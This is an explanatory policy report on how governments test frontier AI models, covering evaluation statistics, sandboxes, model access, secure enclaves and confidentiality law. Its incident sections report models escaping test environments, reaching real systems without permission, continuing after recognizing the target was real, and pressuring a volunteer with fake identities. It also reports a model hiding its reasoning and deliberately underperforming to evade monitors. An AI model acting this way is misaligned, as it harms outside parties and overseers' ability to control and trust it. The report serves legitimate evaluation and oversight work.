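*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats even an honest score as a lower bound on a model's ability. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators didn't draw out its full ability. The score also supports statistical predictions only about tasks from the same set, so a model that solves 60% of practice break-ins won't necessarily break into 60% of real companies.

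### Who else uses it

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial, according to AISI. METR built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect, to which more than 240 people have contributed code. AISI says other government institutions have also adopted Inspect, but doesn't name them.

In January 2025 the American center published a version of AgentDojo that runs on Inspect. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. The two governments also test some models together, including the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Shared software makes it easier to confirm that both sides ran the same test. It isn't publicly known how much of the American center's other work depends on Inspect.

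NIST has also released testing software, Dioptra, but its purpose is to measure how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. According to the General Services Administration, which runs an AI platform for federal employees, the center agreed in 2026 to help it develop more consistent ways to test models before agencies use them. That work could give shared software many more government users, though they would mostly be testing whether a model is good enough to use.

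Inspect is one layer of what a testing institute needs. In June 2026 AISI published an engineering guide that describes four more: isolated environments for running untrusted code, a controlled connection to model providers that records calls and costs, a platform where researchers work with data and computers, and large-scale computing for the biggest open-weight models. AISI took two years to build these. An American team could copy much of the design in far less time, but it would still have to get each part approved for use on its own systems.

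### How many tasks are enough

With 100 independent tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error is 5 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05). The true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be about two standard errors higher or lower, which gives a range of 40% to 60%.

Comparing two models is harder because both scores are uncertain. If each model attempts a separate set of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points (√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1), so the gap must be about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A model that scores 60% may be no better than one that scores 50%. For a 5-point gap to meet the same threshold, each model would need about 770 tasks (2 × 0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 768).

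Evaluators can compare two models more reliably by giving both the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Suppose the second model solves the same 50 tasks as the first, plus 10 more. If the models were equally good, the chance that all 10 disagreements would favor the second model is only about one in a thousand (1 ÷ 2¹⁰). But suppose the second model solves 25 tasks that the first fails, while the first solves 15 that the second fails. The gap is still 10 tasks, but it could easily be luck. Evaluators therefore need the result for each task as well as the total.

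Repeating tasks helps less than it seems to. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks ten times each, always solving 50 of them and never solving the other 50. The repeats add no information about how it would do on new tasks, so the standard error is still 5 points, but a careless evaluator might report 1.6 points by treating all 1,000 results as independent. AISI's HiBayES software accounts for the grouping of results by task. Another AISI tool, optstop, stops repeating tasks once their results are precise or stable enough, which could save a lot of money on agent tests that take weeks of server time.

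### Isolated test environments and cyber ranges

An agent that can run code could damage the evaluator's computers or someone else's. Evaluators therefore run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment where it can act without reaching anything outside. The lightest common version is a container, which separates a group of programs from the rest of a machine but shares the machine's operating system. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, is slower to start but usually a stronger barrier.

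A cyber range is an imitation network for testing hacking skill. It might contain an office's mail server, employee accounts and a database, with weaknesses the designers planted. An agent must link several steps, as a real attacker would, so a range can reveal abilities that short tasks miss. By spring 2026 two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from beginning to end. Designers have to restore the range after every run, or one agent could benefit from what another left behind.

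A sandbox that contains an agent can still reveal information to it. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some research. Such a leak would be a security problem at a weapons laboratory, and it could also spoil a test by revealing to the model that it is being tested.

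### The accidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The models had broken out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI called the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for AI developers, had supplied the test environment. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The two organizations that Anthropic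 could reach had not noticed anything.

Of the three models involved, Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after recognizing that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautioned that a few accidents are not a controlled comparison. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so the operators of a small testbed could go years without a similar accident and wrongly conclude that its isolation works.

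AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as human attackers do. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

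In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, since agents also broke the rules when the instructions were correct.

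Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers milder cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

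### What a testbed needs after these accidents

Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior it found in July. A testbed that runs models with reduced safeguards has to provide that protection itself.

The most obvious change is to keep the internet off by default. AISI now requires a specific reason for each connection and is building finer controls for its ranges. Evaluators can copy the tools an agent is likely to need onto a local server and, before every run, check from inside the environment that outside addresses are unreachable. Fictional companies also need web addresses that no real site uses. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model in Irregular's environment attacked a real website because its address matched that of an invented target. Internet standards reserve the ending ".test" for this kind of use, so no real site can have it.

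Someone also has to watch the test while it runs. The behavior at AISI began on a Saturday, and general security monitoring detected it the following Tuesday. Staff then contained it within about an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since built to look for unexpected internet access or attempts to leave a test environment. When the classifier finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a system needs staff who can respond at night and on weekends, and a budget for servers can easily leave out that expense.

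Instructions should specify which systems an agent may attack and how it may use any connection. Evaluators need to confirm that each task has a permitted solution. Outside contractors need the same checks, since the accidents Anthropic and OpenAI had with Irregular both began with a contractor's environment that neither company had examined closely enough. OpenAI planned to review how it and outside evaluators agree on a test's scope, monitoring and stopping conditions.

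An agent on a closed range has no internet access, so it can't look up a new software flaw or find an unusual tool, and its score may understate what a real attacker could do with it. Simulated websites and services can replace some of what is missing. In September 2026 AISI used simulations to test GPT-6 Astra for attacks through other people's software, without putting a real project at risk. It found such attacks more often than with earlier OpenAI models.

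AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the accident. It resumed most evaluation work around the end of September, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The two-month gap was long for a testing institute because developers release new models every few weeks.

### Secret questions and DualChem

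Many of the more than 200 ready-made tests for Inspect are public, which makes them useful for checking software but less useful for judging a new model. Governments need held-out tests for that, and who writes them depends on the subject. Weapons scientists write nuclear questions, the National Security Agency has a classified cyber benchmark, and companies can write questions on less sensitive subjects.

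DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISSI, was published in October 2026, about 20 months after the partnership was announced. Experts prepared the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level training reviewed them. According to FedScoop, earlier tests had focused on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem asks realistic questions that could serve harmful or legitimate purposes.

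Besides measuring accuracy, Scale found that the models often identified a question's harmful use but answered anyway. Researchers had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This problem is separate from knowledge of chemistry, so a developer could fix it by improving the model's judgment, and the accuracy score on a reduced-safeguard version might not change.

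To keep DualChem secret, the government needs a promise from the developer not to store the questions or train on them, and it needs this before evaluators run the test over a network. Scale also has ties to the industry it tests, because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. That doesn't mean Meta has seen the questions, but it is a good reason for the government to keep some that no company holds.

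### NIST's new evaluation platform

In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a general platform for held-out tests. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs the program, which takes the same approach as the agency's face recognition tests. Outside organizations supply a dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform the task. Developers volunteer models and learn how they compare with others. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that shows the uncertainty of each score.

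The platform opened with three image-analysis tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from only one model, according to NIST (2026). NIST's long-term goal is to have hundreds of tests and enough security for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. Even the finished platform would therefore be unsuitable for classified questions about weapons.

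Its schedule is another obstacle, because NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and a developer with a release date in three weeks can't wait. AITE could still help CAISI by giving NIST practice in handling other people's data and models, and by finding subjects where public tests have become unreliable.

### Moving the software behind an air gap

Test questions need to stay secret, but that is not a good reason to keep the software secret. A developer gains little from knowing how Inspect counts correct answers, but could train a model on the questions. Open code also lets outsiders find mistakes and lets two governments check each other's results. The main risk is that a mistake in Inspect could affect many evaluators at once. An agency can reduce this risk by rescoring a sample of answers with a separate program.

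Inspect's guide assumes an internet connection in many of its examples, so a team has to replace several parts before using it on an air-gapped system:

| Part | With an internet connection | Behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and its supporting packages | Download from a public registry | Scan fixed versions and carry them in |
| Questions | Download, or load a local file | Load a local file |
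| Model under test | Use an account with the developer | Install the weights on local chips |
| Grading model | Use almost any commercial model | Install a second model and compare its grades with experts' |
| Agent's tools | Download when needed | Stock a local library in advance |
| Logs | Share with colleagues | Store as classified, and review anything that leaves |

The team then needs to check the whole installation, not just the model, by running several hundred public tasks on both systems with the same limits. A lower score on the isolated system could come from a missing tool or a weaker grader. Each update to Inspect may need another review, so the team will probably keep an old version for months. It should repeat the comparison whenever it changes versions.

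An air gap would have prevented the accidents on the public internet, because a mistaken setting can't connect an agent to a website when no cable leads there. But a classified network has valuable systems too. An agent that left a cyber range at a weapons laboratory might reach warhead data, so the range needs separate machines with no connection to the rest of the classified network.

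## How government evaluators get access to models, 2024 to 2026

Evaluators can run the same software on nearly any model, but the developer decides which version they test, how long they have it and how closely they can examine it. The table lists six degrees of access, from least to most.

| Access | What evaluators can find out | Developer's main risk | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|---|
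| Public interface | How the released product behaves | Almost none | An account and an isolated test environment |
| Early access | Dangerous abilities before the release | A leak or a delayed launch | Staff and tests that are ready to start |
| Reduced-safeguard version | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Misuse by an evaluator, or by someone who steals a login | Tightly controlled accounts and monitoring |
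| Visible reasoning and logs | Why a model failed, refused or cheated | Competitors could imitate the reasoning | Secure storage and software for searching it |
| Permission to retrain | What a thief or a customer could get out of the model | Methods for removing safeguards could leak | Training examples, and sometimes many more chips |
| Weights on government machines | How the model answers secret questions | Theft of the model | Approved servers, accredited rooms and cleared technicians |

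### Testing before and after release

Tests through the public interface are a poor guide to what a model could do without its safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of requests may prevent evaluators from running enough tests for reliable statistics.

Such limits can also matter before release. The round of agent tests described earlier would produce 400 million tokens (4,000 runs of 100,000 tokens each). To finish it in three days, evaluators would need an account that allowed more than 1,500 tokens a second.

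If evaluators find a problem before release, the company can still delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards. But the earlier evaluators start testing, the more the model may change before release. OpenAI gave outside testers both early versions and the final candidates of GPT-5, according to *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks.

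### Versions with fewer safeguards

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters that check prompts and answers. They can turn off the filters for a single account, but removing the trained refusals requires a separate version of the model, often called "helpful-only".

The Future of Life Institute reported that by November 2025, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai had each given at least one outside tester a version of a model without trained refusals or filters. Google DeepMind had only turned off the filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These details come largely from the companies' own survey answers and describe the deepest access any tester got, so government testers may have had less access.

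According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open only to vetted users. A testing agency could use Mythos without asking Anthropic to build anything new. However, Mythos still has some safeguards, so it could refuse a task it is able to do, and evaluators could miss that ability.

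### Reasoning and logs

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. The full text can help evaluators tell a refusal from a real failure.

Access to a model's written reasoning is becoming less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. An evaluator who relied on the reasoning could therefore mistake a deliberately low score for the model's real ability.

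There is also too much text for people to read. The 400 million tokens in the example are roughly 300 million words, which would take one person 20,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators therefore need tools such as Inspect Scout.

Another problem is that the developer's logs could contain the government's test questions. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they neither log nor keep what evaluators send. Anthropic uses settings that prevent storage, and OpenAI offers them on request where technically feasible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also bars companies that sign it from storing or analyzing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. Evaluators can't easily check whether companies keep these promises.

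### Retraining and looking inside the model

Further training a model on selected examples can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Charnock and colleagues consider this especially valuable for models that customers can retrain, including those with public weights.

If the developer does the training on its own servers, the government only has to supply the training examples, but the developer could see them. Retraining a whole trillion-weight model on government machines would take about 16 terabytes of memory with common methods, which use around 16 bytes per weight. That would require 84 chips with 192 gigabytes each, while holding the model for ordinary use takes six. Methods that train only a small add-on need far less memory.

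Evaluators can also learn from a language model's token probabilities, which users don't normally see. The model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. If it picks a particular dangerous token once in a thousand tries on average, evaluators would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it even once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the developer shared the probabilities, evaluators could read the risk from a single try. Developers worry that outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from these numbers.

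Still deeper access includes activations and gradients. Activations are the values inside the model as it processes text, and gradients measure how much a small change in one number would affect the result. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes methods that use gradients to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers for misbehavior. The Pentagon's tests of Claude could have missed triggers of this kind.

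Tlaie and Farrell also argue that most outside testing without access to a model's internals amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. That criticism doesn't fit cyber ranges, where a successful break-in proves that the model is capable of one, but it is stronger when a model fails for no obvious reason.

Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the access to the model:

- For a minor update or a low-risk model, evaluators would get a reduced-safeguard version, its reasoning and basic information about its training.
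- For a large jump in ability, they would also get permission to retrain the model and see its probabilities.
- For a still larger jump, or when the release depends on the results, they would get full access to activations and gradients.

Charnock and colleagues thought in January 2026 that companies could already provide the middle level of access without much security risk. The evidence that full access reveals more came from models with public weights, and no outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with full access. It would probably reveal more about frontier models too, but nobody had shown how much.

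### Who should hold the weights

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and still let evaluators retrain the model or examine its activations through a controlled connection. A government that installs a model in a secure facility can keep its test questions secret even if the developer forbids retraining. Agreements therefore need separate terms for how deeply evaluators may examine a model and where it runs.

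Developers have good reason to fear that model weights given to the government will be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Even a copy on an air-gapped system at a weapons laboratory adds to the total risk, because the company keeps its own copy and thieves then have two targets. The laboratory's system is probably harder to break into than the company's servers, which need connections to customers.

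Evaluators want their own copy of a model for secrecy and so that they don't depend on an account the company controls. With one, they can also repeat a test years later, after the company has withdrawn the model, to check a disputed result or compare an old model with a new one on the same secret questions.

Most test questions don't justify moving a model's weights to government computers. A developer's servers are good enough for public cyber challenges or harmless biology questions. The case for a government copy is strongest for nuclear questions, because even the answers may be Restricted Data.

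Tlaie and Farrell preferred testing on the company's own premises but thought it was not yet feasible. It would let evaluators examine the model closely without the weights leaving the company. But if the company also controlled the computers used for testing, it might be able to see the test questions.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could protect both the weights and the questions. It is a sealed-off part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. A test might work like this:

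1. The developer and the evaluators agree on a program to run the model, and both inspect its code.
2. The enclave loads the program and issues a signed statement containing the program's digital fingerprint. Both sides check that it matches the code they approved.
3. The developer sends encrypted weights, and the evaluators send encrypted questions. Only the approved program can unlock them.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and releases only what both sides agreed to, such as a score for the developer and full answers for the evaluators.
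5. The program erases the weights and questions.

Deciding what should leave the enclave is hard. Evaluators who receive only a score can't look for cheating or grade unusual answers by hand. Detailed numbers from inside the model might let them work out some of the secrets that the enclave protects. A government could also use a large set of answers to train an imitation of the model, although an ordinary account carries the same risk.

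Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract data from enclaves, especially when they had physical access, so the developer and the government might each object to the other hosting the machine.

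Enclaves seem most promising for secret but unclassified tests such as DualChem, where a leak would spoil a benchmark but not reveal a weapons secret. Classified questions would still need an approved system, even if they were encrypted. An enclave inside a classified cloud region might work for them, since the enclave could protect the model's weights from the government while the region protected the questions.

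### The American agreements

The Commerce Department's center announced its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

The center later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also cover assessments after release and related research. They support classified testing, but NIST did not announce whether any company had promised to hand over its weights.

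By then the center had completed about 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024. The total probably includes models that were already public, so we can't tell from it how often the center finished before a release. Specialists from other agencies gave regular feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, which lets a small center draw on expertise it doesn't have on staff.

*'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House urged Meta, which was missing from the list, to join the voluntary reviews. Executive Order 14409, which has a 30-day window for government testing, also asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

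Britain made its own agreements with some of the same companies. The AI Security Institute expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft on the same day the American center did. A company that works with both governments may have to support two sets of evaluators in the same few days before a launch.

### The joint tests of 2024

In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. That year they jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards.

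The institutes published the results on November 19 and December 18. Anthropic had released its model four weeks before the first report, and OpenAI had released the full o1 model 13 days before the second. The public therefore saw the findings only after launch, though the companies could have seen them earlier.

The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Short tests were normal in 2024. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had only six days that September to evaluate a preview version of o1.

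### How much time evaluators get

Many developers don't disclose how long outside testers had access to a model. miclchen collected the published figures with an AI model, then made spot checks and corrections, so some mistakes may remain. The table shows a selection of these figures.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing |
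| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | American center | One-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | American center | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European code, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most tests. Every period in the table was shorter. Charnock and colleagues found no public sign that any company had given evaluators more than 20 business days. However, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its testers had a model for more than five weeks. xAI didn't name the tester, so the claim is hard to check.

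The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives unusually exact figures for both governments. AISI had three working days to test the model, compared with the eight days it had spent on Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. Finishing the example round of agent tests in three days would take 13 rented servers running day and night. Evaluators with less capacity would have to drop tasks or repeat them fewer times.

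Apollo Research first received a version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 12 days before the release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. A government tester could also decline, but officials would then have no finding to act on when the model came out.

Extra time helps most when evaluators need to design a new test or find out why one failed. If they already have the tests, deeper access can make up for some lost time, because evaluators who can see the model's output probabilities need fewer runs to get precise results. But an expert cannot write and check new chemistry questions in three days, however many chips are available.

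### Britain and the White House

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in September 2026, and the decision caused concern within the British government, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

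The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. That concern is reasonable for a model that is good at hacking, since defenders need time to fix the weaknesses it finds. But the UK institute was one of the few organizations able to check such a model independently, and a delay could push its tests past the release date.

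The institute still had some access to American models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) has separate sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it.

By October 11 the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The episode lasted a few weeks, which is longer than evaluators usually get with a new model. A better-equipped British testbed would not have helped, because the institute had no right to access the model.

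Neither government needs permission to test a model with public weights. With enough chips, evaluators can retrain it, examine its internals and give it secret test questions. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Evaluators can practice these tests on models that are only months behind, although the results may not carry over to the newest models.

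## Contracts and laws that protect developers' secrets

A developer that gives evaluators early access to a model also gives the government information that could hurt the company if it leaked or if officials used it for another purpose. Most of the legal protection for this information comes from laws Congress passed decades before anyone tested a frontier model. These laws protect information a company hands over better than information evaluators discover themselves.

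### What a developer puts at risk

Under American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep private. Model weights and training methods easily qualify. A company that shared them without a promise of confidentiality could lose its legal rights to them even if nothing leaked.

Test logs are also valuable because they can be used for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than making the same advances independently. The 400 million tokens from the earlier example of agent tests would be useful for such training. CyberScoop's *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes a proposal to have NIST help companies resist distillation campaigns by China and other adversaries. The logs may also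 contain working jailbreaks, which attackers could use until the company fixed them.

Early access also reveals when a developer plans to release a model, and a competitor that learned the date and rough scores could bring forward its own launch. A long review also costs the developer sales, and industry representatives argued against a window longer than the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Two leading developers were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, so a leaked test result could soon move share prices.

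Finally, a bad result could become evidence for a regulator or for someone suing the company. The government can act on its concerns quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Whatever prompted the directive, a developer could reasonably worry that its next test results would lead to another. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives developers another reason for caution.

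### What contracts can protect

The law that authorizes CRADAs, the kind of contract behind DualChem, also protects partners' secrets. Agencies must not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information they obtain from a partner, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a*. The page's summary also mentions protection for up to five years, or up to 30 in special cases such as certain nuclear information. Under the statute, those limits apply to new information that the joint work produces, while protection for secrets a partner brings has no fixed end date.

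Five years is long enough for most test results, because companies replace their models every few months. A flaw in a training method could matter for longer if the company kept using the method. The protection for new results is optional, so a developer should ask for it in the contract. The law covers joint research, which may not include a test that officials design and run alone. NIST called its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding. A memorandum of understanding carries the CRADA protections only if it meets the requirements of the CRADA law.

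A nondisclosure agreement can be more specific, naming the people who may see a model, forbidding them to copy its output and setting a date for erasing the logs. It is also the main way to bind outside evaluators. But an agency can't escape a public-records request just by promising secrecy. Federal law also requires its agreements with employees to preserve their right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. If officials broke an agreement, the company could normally sue for money, but that wouldn't make the information secret again.

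### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets, and some other business information, without legal authority. An official who does so can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and must lose their job. The Supreme Court decided in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies can't sue under the act, but they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information unlawfully.

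The act doesn't generally cover contractors, and contractors run all three weapons laboratories. A Livermore chemist who carelessly described an unreleased model at a conference would probably break a contract, but not this law. A separate law against stealing trade secrets covers contractors and allows up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner. It wouldn't apply to the careless chemist either.

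The Trade Secrets Act also restricts disclosure, not use. An official who lawfully reads a test report can keep it secret and still rely on it when deciding whether to buy the company's products or investigate the company.

### The Freedom of Information Act

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Agencies must warn a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, so the company can object.

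Exemption 4 covers commercial information "obtained from" a company, so it may not cover every test result. The developer supplies the weights and technical documents, but when government chemists write the questions, run the test and grade the answers, the government produces the score. An agency could withhold any part that would reveal something the company supplied. It would have more trouble using Exemption 4 to withhold a score alone, such as a model's 67% on a chemistry test, though another exemption might apply.

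How evaluators access a model affects what the public can request from the agency. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the agency doesn't have them, so they can't be requested from it. A copy on a government machine could count as an agency record, and the agency would need an exemption to withhold it. Logs could be requested in either case.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires or allows an agency to withhold. A law passed since late 2009 must cite this exemption by its section number to qualify. Agencies do not have to argue that each document is confidential, because Congress has already decided that this kind of information can be withheld. Neither exemption lets an agency keep records from Congress, and a court can still order a company or an agency to produce documents in a lawsuit.

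A statute that promises confidentiality can also give a company a right to compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe Monsanto money for disclosing pesticide data the company had given to regulators while a law guaranteed confidentiality, but not for disclosing data submitted without that guarantee. Developers therefore have good reason to want a new law as well as a contract.

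Britain has similar exemptions for trade secrets and for information given in confidence. However, officials who want to withhold information to prevent harm to commercial interests must also weigh the public interest in releasing it.

### The clauses in the two bills

The U.S. House bill H.R. 9363 and the U.S. Senate bill S. 3952 would each add a statutory protection for developers' secrets, but they restrict different things. The table compares the June 16 text of H.R. 9363 with S. 3952.

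| | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Anything a developer or evaluator shares with the center's director | Anything the contributing company considers confidential |
| FOIA requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Access within government | No limit | Only the center or, in the testbed program, only NIST |
| Publication | Shared information with consent, evaluations at the director's choice | Combined information that doesn't identify companies |
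| Use to regulate the company | Barred at every level of government | Not mentioned |
| End of protection | After 5 years | After 7 years for the testbed program, no limit for the center |

The ban on regulatory use in H.R. 9363 is broad. If a developer told the center that its new model had helped testers plan a nerve agent attack, neither California nor the federal export-control bureau could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The ban would make companies more willing to report bad news, but it could stop officials from responding to the most serious findings.

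The bill doesn't define "regulate". Canceling a purchase probably isn't regulation, and neither is a private lawsuit, so the clause would not have protected Anthropic from losing its Pentagon contracts. Another provision leaves existing reporting duties unchanged. If a company reports the same accident to a state and to the center, the state should presumably be able to act on the report it received. The confidentiality clause doesn't make this clear, and a company could argue that sharing the facts with the center bars the state from using them.

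The bill also lets the director publish evaluations without consent, but requires consent to publish what a company shared. A score would probably count as an evaluation. An example of the model's output is harder to classify, because the evaluators wrote the question but the developer supplied the model.

The director could also share information with similar centers in friendly countries. The American exemption from FOIA would not bind British officials, so a developer might want its contract to require Britain's AI Security Institute to give the information the same protection.

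The confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 is part of a section that would end after five years, and nothing in the bill preserves the protection for information that companies shared before then. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, also expires unless Congress renews it, but it continues to protect information obtained while it was in force. Congress could fix the problem by adding the same provision to H.R. 9363.

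### Would S. 3952 shut out other agencies?

NIST and the Energy Department would run the testbed program together, but the text, read literally, would let only NIST and the contributing company see what the company considers confidential. That would exclude a weapons scientist at Livermore, a hacker at the National Security Agency, and a biologist at Fort Detrick.

This would be especially awkward for a nuclear test. NIST's staff could see the unreleased model but might lack the clearances to read its answers, and the laboratory staff who could read them would not be allowed to see the model. The center could also have trouble getting feedback from specialists at other agencies, as it does now.

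There are several ways around the restriction:

- NIST could borrow specialists from other agencies and count them as its own staff. A laboratory scientist who joined under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act would also come under the Trade Secrets Act, which would close the gap for contractors.
- The developer could sign a separate agreement with the Energy Department, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already done, and share the model outside the program.
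- Lawyers could argue that "confidential content" means documents rather than the model itself. This is a weak argument, since the weights are the most confidential thing a developer has.
- The developer could decide not to treat the material as confidential, but it would then lose the exemption from FOIA as well.

The bill's allowance for combined, anonymous information doesn't help much. There are so few frontier developers that a report about an unnamed model due for release next week would probably identify the company. A chemist also needs a model's logs to grade it, and a summary of several models couldn't replace them.

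The restriction looks like a drafting mistake, because it works against the cooperation that the rest of the bill is meant to create. Congress could fix it by giving access to evaluators the center approves, wherever they work, and holding them to the same rules and penalties as the center's staff.

### The lawsuit over the testing framework

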